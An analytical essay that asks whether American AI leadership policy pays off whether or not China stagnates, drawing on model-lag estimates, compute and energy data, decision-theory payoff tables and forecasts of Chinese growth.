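# Does the US-China AI Race Justify American Leadership Efforts Whether or Not China Stagnates?

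## The AI race and American leadership policy

The AI race is the contest, real or perceived, between the United States and China to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence first. The United States has responded with a policy of leadership, which aims to keep it ahead in the most advanced technologies, especially AI. Leadership measures are the policies the government pursues in the name of that aim, including research funding, visas for skilled immigrants, lighter regulation, and export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China.

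One defence of these measures is the win-win argument. If China keeps advancing, the measures keep the United States ahead of a powerful rival. If China stagnates, meaning that its growth, its catching up or its technology stalls for a long time, the United States still has the new technology and the growth that comes with it. The government should therefore adopt the measures now, without waiting to learn whether China will stagnate.

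Pursuing American AI leadership without knowing whether China will stagnate is like insulating a roof in autumn. The insulation saves a lot of money in a harsh winter and a little in a mild one, but whether it is worth buying depends on its price and on what else the money could buy.

### The Action Plan and Congress

The main statement of current policy is *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. It groups its recommendations to federal agencies under three headings. "Accelerate AI Innovation" covers removing rules that the administration considers burdensome, spreading AI through government and industry, and supporting research. "Build American AI Infrastructure" covers faster permits for chip factories and data centres, a bigger electricity supply, and training for the workers who build this infrastructure. "Lead in International AI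 Diplomacy and Security" covers exporting American AI to allies, enforcing export controls more strictly, and checking the strongest models for national-security risks. A government with no rival might still want most of the measures under the first two headings, but export controls make sense only if there is a rival to slow down.

The plan also backs open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the best American models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the company's own service, while most of the best Chinese models are open-weight. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, testimony to a House committee published by the Brookings Institution, the policy analyst Kyle Chan (2026) agreed with the White House that the shortage of strong American open models helps China spread its technology abroad. American companies earn far more from their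 models, but Chan reported that Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site where developers share models.

"Leadership" can mean having the best models, the most computing power, the widest use or the power to set technical standards, and a country can be ahead on one and behind on another. The American AI Exports Program pursues the widest use by promoting sales abroad of American AI as a complete package. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, an advocacy paper, gives as its main reason for the programme that "the country with the largest ecosystem will win". CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* came after the administration blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. The Washington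 think tank warned that restrictions gain time at best, and that the American edge depends on keeping foreign talent, widening access to education and building up research at home.

Both parties in Congress support keeping the American lead in AI. Members of both backed that aim at a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June 2026, titled "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance", according to Quaggin (2026) in *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America*, a report for the South China Morning Post. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said the country must not let China gain a technological edge. Senator Jim Banks called beating China in AI the contest that matters most for America's future, because the leading nation "will set the terms of the world's economy" and have the military advantage. David Feith (2026), a former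 National Security Council official, focused his testimony on export controls as the means of preserving the American advantage. Several bills before Congress have the same purpose, including the Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act.

Agreement on the aim has not settled how to pursue it. In December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds, in Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, described the controls as at a crossroads between robust enforcement and a more transactional approach to dealings with Beijing.

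### How far ahead the United States is

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In late 2026 the highest-scoring models are American. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Hardly anyone disputes that the United States leads, but three estimates from the last three months of the year differ considerably on the size of the lead.

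Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, estimated that American frontier laboratories led their Chinese counterparts by six to nine months in *America and China*, a November essay in the Hoover Institution's online magazine Freedom Frequency. In October, Alexander Barry had compared models on cybersecurity alone for Epoch AI. His *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. In December, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) put the lag of open-weight models at 93 days in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

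Raschka's method is the easiest to follow. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high to when the developer published the weights. He used the same index from 2024 to 2026 to keep the scale constant. The leading open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337 points and a lag of 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Fable 5.2 had since moved the frontier to 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and a lag of 177 days. China therefore leads the United States by about three months among models that anyone can download.

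Part of the disagreement comes from which dates are used to measure the lag. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The other 29 days accrued because no better open-weight model appeared afterward. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, before it released the weights. Counted from that day, the lag would have been 52 days. Because a company can hold a model for some time before outsiders can download it, comparing open-weight models is an imperfect way to compare countries.

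The choice of test matters more. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026, while Barry later found a gap of six to seven months on cybersecurity. The gap also varies within cybersecurity. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026. The model performed about as well as an American model from four months earlier on narrow tasks, and about as well as one from seven months earlier in longer simulated attacks.

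The measured gap also depends on whether the test questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Open models were four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public data and eight to ten months behind on the eight with private data. A likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to problems they can look up. If so, public benchmarks understate how far open models lag, and private ones better measure how they handle unfamiliar work.

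All these comparisons cover only released models, and American companies have stronger ones in-house. The economist Noah Smith made this point on his blog, Noahpinion, after Z.ai announced that GLM-5.3 had slightly beaten Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, at finding software flaws, with 84.5% against 83.8%. GLM-5.3 was well behind at turning those flaws into working attacks, with 54.4% against 78.0%. Anthropic had released a preview of Mythos four months before GLM-5.3 came out, but it had finished training the model in January and held it back over cybersecurity concerns. Measured from the end of training, the gap is about seven months. Chinese companies have unreleased models too, though Smith thinks that a company following close behind has fewer reasons to delay a release.

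For models sold to the public, a lead of three or four months on general tests seems well supported. A lead of more than half a year is plausible on harder or less familiar tasks, and for the laboratories' internal models. Wang's range fits this larger gap, but he names no test or pair of models, so it is best read as an informed judgement.

Others doubt that the lead will hold. In the Associated Press report *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University called it "narrow and fragile." The report also cited a Stanford institute's finding that China appeared to be erasing the lead this year. One release can shift the lead considerably. The average four-month lag that Epoch AI measured equaled 8 points on its index, and Claude Fable 5.2 alone raised the record by 5. A model that trails by only a few months can also still be dangerous.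 Bogaart and colleagues report that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each.

### Chips, energy, talent and money

AI models depend on compute, the computing power used to train and run them. Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips, and serving more users takes more chips. Developers also need electricity to power the chips, researchers to find ways to get more from each calculation, and money to pay for it all. They can partly make up for a shortage of one input with more of another, which is why China has stayed as close to the United States as it has despite a shortage of chips.

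The United States is far ahead of China in chips. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which agrees with Wang's ratio of roughly seven to one. Parrack (2026) puts the ratio at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* These numbers are rough, and a tally by location counts chips that Chinese laboratories rent abroad as the host country's.

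Parrack argues that this ratio is the real American advantage and matters much more than a few months' lead in research. More compute lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. It also lets a country use more AI in its economy and, if necessary, its armed forces. If he is right, the United States would still be well ahead even if its lead in models disappeared.

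China's own chips are improving. According to Kyle Chan, they made up nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025. Nvidia had held 90% or more of that market before 2023. Individually, Chinese chips remain well behind Nvidia's, so Huawei, the largest Chinese supplier, links hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity. Manufacturing is the tightest limit. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the older machines produce more defective chips, which raises the price of each usable one. Wang expects Chinese chips to need at least another decade to come close to the leading American ones.

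Chinese laboratories have therefore learned to economise on computing power. They favour designs that use only a fraction of a model's parameters for each piece of text, and they store those parameters as less precise numbers, which take less work to process. They also use distillation, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies accuse several of them of doing this on a large scale through disguised accounts. Chan considers the accusation serious, but he thinks distillation can improve a model only so far, and he credits Chinese researchers with real inventions.

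Energy is China's great strength. Wang counts nearly 2,000 gigawatts of new generating capacity there since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. This slightly overstates China's lead, since about 80% of the 540 gigawatts it added in 2025 was wind and solar, which run at full power only some of the time. Chan cites a forecast that American data centres will use 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, equivalent to about 49 gigawatts running constantly. Even at a fifth of their capacity, China's 2025 additions would still produce more than twice that. Meanwhile, American developers are waiting for permits, grid connections and transformers.

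The United States has about as large a lead in AI spending. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025, and Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

It is harder to tell which country leads in talent. Wang judges that China has more AI researchers, and Chinese researchers have made up as much as half of those represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. But many of the best Chinese researchers work in American laboratories because of the pay, colleagues and compute. Noahpinion argues that the Trump administration could squander the American lead by pushing these researchers out of the country.

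Wang himself used to think China was better placed in the long run, because it had nearly everything it needed except chips. He changed his mind over the past year, mainly because the gap in compute kept widening. That judgement concerns one input, and each leadership measure also affects particular inputs: export controls affect China's chips, permits affect American electricity, and visas affect the supply of researchers. Because these measures differ in cost and in how much they depend on what China does, the win-win argument has to be assessed separately for each one, by asking in which of China's possible futures it would leave the United States better off than the alternatives.

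## What it means for a policy to pay off either way

Several writers have supplied parts of the win-win argument, mostly in essays on China policy as a whole that treat AI as one technology among many. They do not all draw the same conclusions.

### Where the argument comes from

Part of the idea is that a strong rival is good for the United States. In *The China Challenge Can Help America Avert Decline* (2020), Kurt Campbell, a former assistant secretary of state for East Asia, and Rush Doshi, who ran the Brookings Institution's work on China strategy, wrote that an outside competitor "has often pushed the United States to become its best self". They traced five waves of American worry about decline since the 1930s and argued that the worry tended to bring on reform. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, for example, the federal government built up research and education in ways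 that kept the country ahead in technology for decades. Because they saw the contest with China as mainly economic and technological, they thought the United States could compete by making investments that its own workers needed anyway. China was also one of the few subjects on which a divided Congress could agree, so the rivalry made those investments easier to pass.

Earlier the same year, Tarun Chhabra, Scott Moore and Dominic Tierney made a similar case to the American left in an essay on the Brookings website. They argued that Americans accept higher taxes and more public spending when they face a foreign rival. Federal spending rose from $6.8 billion in 1938 to $98.3 billion in 1945, and in the early Cold War the government built a national highway system and gave schools and science far more money. They wrote that the rivalry even contributed to the end of school segregation, because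 the attorney general told the Supreme Court that discrimination helped communist propaganda. They also claimed that when rivalry eased in the 1920s, the 1970s and the 1990s, governments cut taxes and regulation, and progress at home stalled. To compete with China, they wanted Washington to double or triple federal research spending and make it easier for foreign students and entrepreneurs in critical fields to become citizens.

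This history is weaker support than it looks. The jump in spending after 1938 paid for a world war, which is poor evidence about peacetime rivalry, and the New Deal, the first reform on Campbell and Doshi's list, was a response to an economic collapse. The two essays also describe the 1990s very differently. Chhabra, Moore and Tierney see a decade when the country lacked a rival and drifted, while Campbell and Doshi see one when the United States mastered information technology and became the unrivalled superpower. Both can be right, because the first essay is mostly about equality and public spending and the second is about technology and power. But the case for investing in AI is also about technology and power, and the United States did well on both in the 1990s without a close rival, though Cold War research had laid much of the groundwork.

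A rival can unite people who want the same policy for different reasons. Congress passed the BUILD Act of 2018, which created an agency that can spend up to $60 billion on development abroad, largely because members of both parties worried about China's lending programme. Ted Yoho, a Republican congressman, supported the act on national-security grounds and was happy for others to support it as humanitarian aid.

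A milder version of the idea appeared on newspaper opinion pages in 2021. In this version, rivalry only prompts Americans to make investments that were already overdue. If so, the investments were worth making before China became a rival and will still be worth making if it stops being one.

ChinaFile's 2023 essay *Debating Whether China Is Getting Stronger or Weaker Won’t Make U.S. Policy* comes closest to addressing both futures explicitly. It points out that either view of China makes Washington hurry. People who see China rising want to act before it overtakes the United States, and people who see it declining want to act before it gambles on a war over Taiwan. The essay recommends that the United States instead rebuild its strength at home and give its alliances purposes that will last whatever Beijing does. In *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet* (2024), Ryan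 Hass, a former China director at the National Security Council, similarly argued that the contest will depend on how well each country performs, so Washington should invest in its own strengths and stop fixating on countering China.

Neither essay recommends a race. Hass expects a long contest with a China that "is not going anywhere", so he does not need to show that the investment would be worthwhile if China stagnated. Anyone who cites these two essays in support of the win-win argument for AI has to show that leadership measures are the kind of renewal the essays recommend.

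### Writers who draw other conclusions from a weaker China

Some writers consider the same two futures and see no need to hurry. In the Cato Institute paper *China: Rise or Demise?*, the political scientist John Mueller (2021) argued that even a rising China would pose little threat, because its government depends on trade and a war would do it great harm. A stagnating China's leaders would be busy with problems at home. In both cases, Mueller thought, there was little the United States could or should do to change China's course, so it should wait and profit from trade in the meantime. *Stop Obsessing About China*, in Foreign Affairs, made a related case that Beijing would not end American dominance, disputing a growing consensus that Washington had to do much more to prevent that.

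Mueller's argument has the same form as the win-win argument but reaches the opposite conclusion, that restraint is better whichever future arrives. The two sides disagree about how well each policy would turn out in the same futures. However, Mueller had military balancing, sanctions and threats in mind, and his reasons for thinking them useless do not apply to research spending that makes Americans richer.

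Hal Brands argues in *China Is a Declining Power* that a weakening China is a reason for alarm, because a country is most dangerous when its relative power is peaking and about to fade. He gives Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 as examples. Hass objects that there is no public evidence that China's leaders believe they are peaking. If Brands is right, though, stagnation could come with a war, and a research programme that takes ten years to produce results would not help much in a war that starts in three years.

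Many who reject the "no hurry" conclusion argue that China is not weakening. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, called worries about China's decline premature and said the greater near-term danger was that Washington would fail to muster enough strength. Campbell and Doshi, in Foreign Affairs (2025), argued that the new consensus about a weakened China dangerously underestimates it. These replies may be correct, but the win-win argument should not depend on them, since it claims that leadership measures are worthwhile whether or not China stagnates.

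### The premises and the payoff table

Written out in full, the win-win argument runs as follows:

1. China will either keep advancing or stagnate, and the United States has to choose its policy before it knows which.
2. If China keeps advancing, leadership measures will leave the United States better off, because it will stay ahead of a strong rival.
3. If China stagnates, the measures will still leave the United States better off, because it will have the technology and the growth.
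4. The measures do not change the chance that either future arrives.
5. The United States should therefore adopt the measures now.

The conclusion follows only if the policy does not change the chances that China stagnates. This premise is false for some measures, such as export controls, which are meant to make China's technology more likely to stall.

Decision theorists lay out a choice like this as a table. As the encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* explains, the rows are the acts a person can choose, and the columns are the states of the world outside that person's control. Each cell holds the result of one act in one state.

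| | China keeps advancing | China stagnates |
|---|---|---|
| **Adopt leadership measures** | The United States stays ahead of a strong rival | The United States has the technology and the growth, and a weaker rival |
| **Do not adopt them** | The United States may fall behind | The United States saves the money and goes without the technology |

The bottom row is vague because a government that does not spend money on AI will do something else with it, such as cut taxes or fund medical research. Whether leadership measures leave the country "better off" depends on which alternative they are compared with.

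### Dominance, expected value and regret

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the argument. Suppose that investing in American leadership is worth 8 to the United States if China keeps advancing and 2 if China stagnates, after subtracting the cost. Doing nothing is worth 0 in both cases.

A choice dominates its alternative if it does better in every possible state of the world. Here, investing dominates doing nothing, since its payoffs of 8 and 2 are both more than 0. A person with a dominant choice can ignore forecasts, provided the choice does not affect how likely each state is.

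Expected value is the average of a choice's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If p is the probability that China stagnates, the expected value of investing is 8 × (1 − p) + 2 × p, or 8 − 6p. It falls from 8 when stagnation is impossible to 2 when it is certain, so the investment pays off either way in the limited sense that its expected value is positive at any p.

A policy that is worth more than zero in both cases can still be worse than another use of the same money. Suppose the best alternative is worth 3 whether China advances or stagnates. Investing no longer dominates, because its lower payoff of 2 is less than 3. It has the higher expected value only when 8 − 6p is more than 3, so p must be below 5/6, or about 83%.

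That still looks like a good case for investing, since few people are 83% sure that China will stagnate. But the threshold depends heavily on the 8, the assumed value of staying ahead of an advancing China. If that value were only 4, the expected value of investing would be 4 − 2p, and investing would beat the alternative only if the chance of stagnation were below 50%. The value of staying ahead is contested, and it therefore matters as much as any forecast about China.

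Minimax regret is a rule for people who do not trust themselves to assign probabilities. The regret of a choice in a given state of the world is the gap between what it yields and what the best choice in that state would have yielded. The rule is to pick the choice whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Worth if China advances | Worth if China stagnates | Regret if China advances | Regret if China stagnates | Largest regret |
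|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | 8 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Best other use** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Minimax regret favours investing, because the United States' regret would be at most 1 if it invested. Intuitively, wasting some money preparing for a rival that fades is a smaller mistake than failing to prepare for one that does not. This reasoning probably explains the appeal of the win-win argument better than dominance does.

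The rules can disagree. If p is 0.9, investing has an expected value of 2.6, which is lower than that of the other use. Minimax regret still favours investing because it doesn't depend on how likely each future is. A third rule, maximin, picks the option with the best worst case. At every p, that is the other use, whose worst result is 3, compared with 2 for investing.

Oddly, the choice between two options under minimax regret can also depend on a third. Suppose the government could also make deep cuts to military spending, worth 9 if China stagnates and 0 if it advances. The largest regrets are now 7 for investing, 6 for the other use and 8 for the cuts. The option with the smallest maximum regret is now the other use instead of investing, although the payoffs of both are unchanged. Anyone who defends leadership measures with minimax regret should therefore say which options they compared.

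With the same numbers and p at one half, investing now has an expected value of 5. A government that could learn China's future first would invest if China was advancing and choose the other use if it was stagnating, for an average of 5.5. Learning the answer first is therefore worth 0.5, and it would be worth nothing only if investing beat the other use in both futures. Waiting makes sense only if the delay loses less than 0.5. In AI the loss could be large, because a lead of a few months can disappear in less time than it would take to learn whether an economy has stagnated. This argument depends on that loss, so it gives no reason to act early to someone who thinks the technology will be just as easy to buy or copy later.

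### When the choice changes the odds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. In a table with "pass" and "fail" as its columns, not studying dominates, but the table is useless because studying makes him more likely to pass. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses the same example to teach the rule that the states in such a table must be independent of the acts.

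The win-win argument has the same flaw as the student's reasoning if American policy affects what China does. In another invented example with two futures, China either sprints, meaning that it makes a crash effort to build the most capable AI first, or does not.

| | China does not sprint | China sprints | Chance that China sprints | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | 10 | 4 | 0.7 | 5.8 |
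| **Do not invest** | 9 | 3 | 0.4 | 6.6 |

Investing is worth one point more than not investing in each column, but in this example it also raises the chance of a sprint from 0.4 to 0.7. The expected value of investing is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, and the expected value of not investing is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6. The country therefore does better by not investing, even though investing is worth more in either future.

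A sprint lowers the outcome by 6 in both rows, so each extra percentage point in the chance of a sprint lowers the expected outcome by 0.06. Investing brings a sure gain of 1, so it loses only if it raises the chance of a sprint by more than 1/6, or about 17 percentage points. Investing could also make a sprint less likely. If a large American lead discouraged China and cut the chance of a sprint from 0.4 to 0.2, the expected outcome of investing would be 8.8, and the case for it would be much stronger than the table's columns suggest.

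The dominance argument depends on whether American policy causes the sprint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes acts that bring about an outcome from acts that are merely a sign of it. Suppose a scientific breakthrough led both governments to spend heavily on AI at the same moment. American spending would then be a good predictor of Chinese spending without causing it, and cutting American spending would not slow China down. Under causal decision theory, the chance of a sprint would be the same in both rows, and dominance would hold again. Some philosophers reject this theory, but it is hard to see why a mere sign should matter to a government deciding what to do about a rival.

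*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies similar reasoning to a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most competent people at every cognitive task. It starts with the case for racing, which treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing dominates, since a country gets 4 instead of 3 if the other doesn't race, and 2 instead of 0 if it does. Yet both countries would be better off if neither raced.

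They then lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the first country to build AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals for good. They set the payoff of a mutual race at 1 because of its dangers. With these payoffs, a country gains by racing only if its rival races too. The numbers are as arbitrary as the ones above, and the philosophers say that only their order matters.

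Their other objection is that a country's policy can change its rival's choice. Racing may convince the rival that it has to race too or be dominated, while holding back leaves time to try deterrence and agreements. Mueller made a broader version of this point about military policy, warning that the United States could turn China into a threat by treating it as one. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one state's steps to make itself safer make another feel threatened and respond in kind.

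How strong this effect is for AI depends partly on whether China is already racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought in 2025 that it was not, because governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds no obvious public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but warns that China may feel compelled to try if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted. Public behaviour is limited evidence, since a government could keep a crash programme secret.

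China also seems to have its own reasons to push ahead. Hass describes Xi Jinping's growth strategy as built on technology and industrial policy, which does not depend on what Washington does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank opposed to a halt on superintelligence, pointed to Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a roadmap for building it. The more China would do anyway, the less American policy can change the odds. None of these sources measures the effect, so we don't know whether it is nearer 2 points or 30. It probably differs between measures, because giving a Chinese-born engineer a visa looks much less like a sprint than banning chip sales does.

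### Four conditions

For a leadership measure to be worth adopting whatever happens to China, it has to meet four conditions.

1. It must bring a gain in each future. Research funding can plausibly do this, but export controls need a rival to slow down.

2. It must also bring more than the best other use of the same money and effort. If it does so in both futures, nobody needs a forecast. If it does so only when China advances, it may still be a good bet, but the case now depends on how likely stagnation is.

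3. The measure must not make the worse future more likely, or must do so by too little to cancel the gain. Someone who defends a measure on the grounds that it will slow China has already accepted that policy changes the odds, and so has to consider that it might change them in the wrong direction.

4. The table must not leave out any large cost. In the first example, with stagnation as likely as not, investing has an expected value of 5. If it also added a 1% chance of a loss of 500, that risk alone would cancel the whole gain. In the game-theory model of Roussel and colleagues, a country's best choice can switch from racing to pausing once the cost of losing control of a superintelligent AI is high enough compared with the prize for winning.

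## What it would mean for China to stagnate

China could stagnate in three different ways, which the win-win argument combines into a single future. Its economy could grow slowly. It could stop catching up with the American economy, even while growing quickly, if the United States grew just as fast. Or its technology could stall. One of these can happen without the others, and a China with a weak economy and strong AI would be a very different rival from one that was weak in both.

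### Slow growth

China's economy grew 4.5% year on year in the third quarter of 2026, according to official data in Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). Growth over the first nine months was 4.6%. This rate is within the government's 2026 target of 4.5% to 5%, which is the lowest in decades, according to The New Indian Express' *IMF cuts China's 2026 economic growth forecast to 4.5%* (2026).

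By ordinary standards, 4.5% growth is not stagnation; the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects Japan to grow 0.7% this year. But China's growth is uneven. In the first nine months, high-tech manufacturing grew 14.3%, output of industrial robots 29.1% and goods trade 18.8%. Over the same period, the value of retail goods sales rose only 1.1% and investment in property development fell 20.6%, according to EconoTimes' *China's Economy Grows 4.5% in Third Quarter as Property Investment Falls* (2026). The research firm Trivium China (2026) found in July that factories supplying the global AI build-out were expanding, while most other manufacturers were cutting investment sharply because domestic demand was weak.

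Many economists doubt China's official growth rate, mainly because the official investment figures conflict. Beijing publishes a monthly count of spending on buildings, infrastructure and machinery, and separately estimates how much investment adds to GDP. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, pointed out that the monthly count fell by about 5.3% in the first half of 2026, while the GDP accounts showed investment adding 1.5 points to growth. Rhodium Group had noticed the same contradiction a year earlier. Its *China's Economy* concluded that true growth in 2025 was about half the official rate, and added that no economy on record has grown 5% a year through several years of falling prices.

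There is a more innocent explanation for the gap. The monthly count includes the cost of land, so it exaggerates the fall in construction when a property market collapses, according to *Q2 GDP*, an analysis by the Chinese financial news service Yicai Global. Companies have also been restocking, which adds to investment in the GDP accounts. Rhodium's analysts accept that the two measures are defined differently but think the differences are too small to explain the gap.

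Econbrowser's *Official GDP vs. Alternatives* (2026) compares the estimates for 2025, and The Standard's *China economy grew below 3 pc in 2025 half of official target* gives Rhodium's forecast for 2026.

| Source | Growth in 2025 | Growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Official data | 5.0% | 4.6% (first nine months) |
| BOFIT | about 4% | 1.2% to 4.7% (July estimate) |
| Rhodium Group | 2.5% to 3% | 1% to 2.5% (forecast) |

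China's growth is probably below the official rate, but nobody can say with confidence by how much. BOFIT's figures for 2026 range from near-stagnation to slightly above the official rate.

Forecasters agree that growth will slow further. The IMF's yearly review, *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), projected that growth would fall to 4.0% in 2027 and 3.4% by 2030 unless China made major reforms. China's labour force is shrinking, although a later retirement age will add back about 0.2 points of growth a year. New investment earns less than it used to. Productivity is growing more slowly as Chinese companies near the technological frontier and have less to copy. The IMF expects the combined debt of government, companies and households to rise from 313% of GDP in 2025 to 347% in 2030.

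Even so, China's economy would be about 21% larger in 2030 than in 2025 on the IMF's projected path, which assumes no financial crisis. The IMF estimates that a shock as severe as the one in 2008 would leave output 5.4% below that path after five years.

New industries are unlikely to restore the old growth rate. *China's "New" Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% GDP Growth* (Tian, Wright and Feng, 2026) uses official tables of what each industry buys and sells to estimate that China's old growth drivers (property, traditional infrastructure and petrol cars) shrank from 23% of GDP in 2023 to 17% in 2025. The new ones (electric vehicles, batteries, solar power, power construction, AI and robotics) grew only from 5.5% to 6.3%. Growth of 5% a year needs about two percentage points from new investment. To supply that, the new industries other than electric vehicles would have to expand sevenfold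 in five years, even if the old ones stopped shrinking.

### An end to catching up

Most headlines about which economy is the largest compare countries in dollars at market exchange rates, so inflation and the exchange rate matter as well as real growth. China's economy officially grew 5% in real terms in 2025 but only 3.9% in nominal yuan, because prices fell by about 1%. American prices kept rising, which makes the American economy larger in dollars even when it produces no more.

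Wells Fargo's economists now expect China's economy to overtake that of the United States in 2049 instead of the early 2040s, according to a forecast republished by Action Forex as *China's Ascension to Top Economy Delayed… Again* (2026). They attribute the delay to a population that is shrinking and ageing faster than expected, persistent deflation and rising private debt. They also assume that the yuan gains 1% a year against the dollar, or about 26% by 2049, so roughly a fifth of China's projected output in dollars that year would come from the yuan's appreciation.

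If the yuan strengthens as currency markets expect, the same growth and inflation forecasts have China overtaking the United States in 2038. When the bank's economists instead extended the IMF's projections, which hold the currency steady, China never did. Because the exchange rate can move the date by eleven years, the date is a poor guide to how many chips or engineers China will have.

The consultancy Capital Economics also expects China never to take first place, partly because it thinks AI will raise productivity in rich countries, especially the United States. If leadership measures help produce those gains, they also make China more likely to stop catching up. Stagnation in this sense would then be partly a result of American policy, and a payoff table that treats the two as independent would be wrong, though the dependence it leaves out favors the United States.

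On official figures, China's real output is still growing faster than America's, so China is still catching up, though more slowly. Rhodium's figures put China's growth at 1% to 2.5%, roughly the American rate in an ordinary year, so on those figures it has probably stopped catching up.

### Stalled technology

There is little sign in 2026 that Chinese technology has stalled. The best Chinese models are months behind the best American ones, and China's semiconductor exports more than doubled in the year to June. The IMF reported that AI was spreading rapidly across the Chinese economy, and its directors praised the country's advances in the technology.

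China's AI sector is also small enough for a slowing economy to afford. Tian and colleagues put its output and investment at 1.26 trillion yuan in 2025, up from 0.79 trillion in 2023. That is growth of 26% a year, but the total is still only about 0.9% of GDP. Beijing has set up a national venture capital fund meant to raise up to 1 trillion yuan for priority industries, a large sum relative to the AI sector.

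GDP can also be a misleading measure of technological success. Chinese factories made more solar panels in 2025 than in 2023, but the value of their output fell 38% because prices collapsed. So China can dominate an industry that is shrinking as a share of its economy.

Some evidence points the other way. Tian and colleagues estimate that China's AI chip designers and chip factories spent 64 billion yuan on capital investment in both 2023 and 2025, so investment was flat in the area where China is furthest behind. Weak demand at home leaves AI companies with fewer paying customers. The export boom also depends partly on foreign spending on AI (Michigan Public, *China's economy grows 4.3% in Q2, slowest since late 2022*, 2026), and a fall in that spending would hurt Chinese suppliers too.

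Separating the economy from AI gives four possible futures.

| | China's AI advances | China's AI stalls |
|---|---|---|
| **China's economy advances** | A rival that can pay for the best models and spread them widely | A large, rich country that has to buy or copy its AI |
| **China's economy stalls** | A narrower rival, strong where the state concentrates money | A rival that is fading in both |

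The evidence from 2026 best fits a China whose economy is stalling while its AI advances. The fit is exact only if growth is near Rhodium's estimate. On official figures, the economy has slowed but is still growing, which puts China somewhere between that future and one in which both its economy and its AI advance. Hardly any evidence suggests that its AI has stalled.

China may not stay in that position. Its government told the IMF that it expects widespread use of AI to raise productivity significantly, which would lift the economy as well. Or years of weak growth could eventually leave China's AI industry short of money and customers.

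### The peak China debate

The best-known case that China's power is near its height is *Danger Zone* (2022), by the political scientist Michael Beckley and the historian Hal Brands. It argues that China rose thanks to conditions that have since reversed. China's huge working-age population is now shrinking. The country once had enough land, water and energy, but now imports much of its food and fuel. The Communist Party allowed local officials and private companies some freedom to experiment, much of which Xi Jinping has taken away. Many foreign governments that once welcomed China's growth now try to contain it.

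The economic part of this argument has held up well. The IMF also bases its forecast on China's ageing population, and USCC's *China Bulletin* (2026), from a commission that advises Congress on China, reported that new bank lending fell 17% in the first half of the year. The progress of Chinese AI fits the argument much less well.

An essay published by Brookings in early 2021 listed many of the same weaknesses but drew a calmer lesson. It warned against "ten-foot-tall syndrome", a Cold War phrase for seeing a rival as a giant, and argued that anxiety about China leads to bad decisions. It also rejected Campbell and Doshi's argument from the year before that the United States should use the Chinese threat to push through reforms at home. The essay predicted that politicians would use the threat against each other and that allies who did not share the alarm would drift away.

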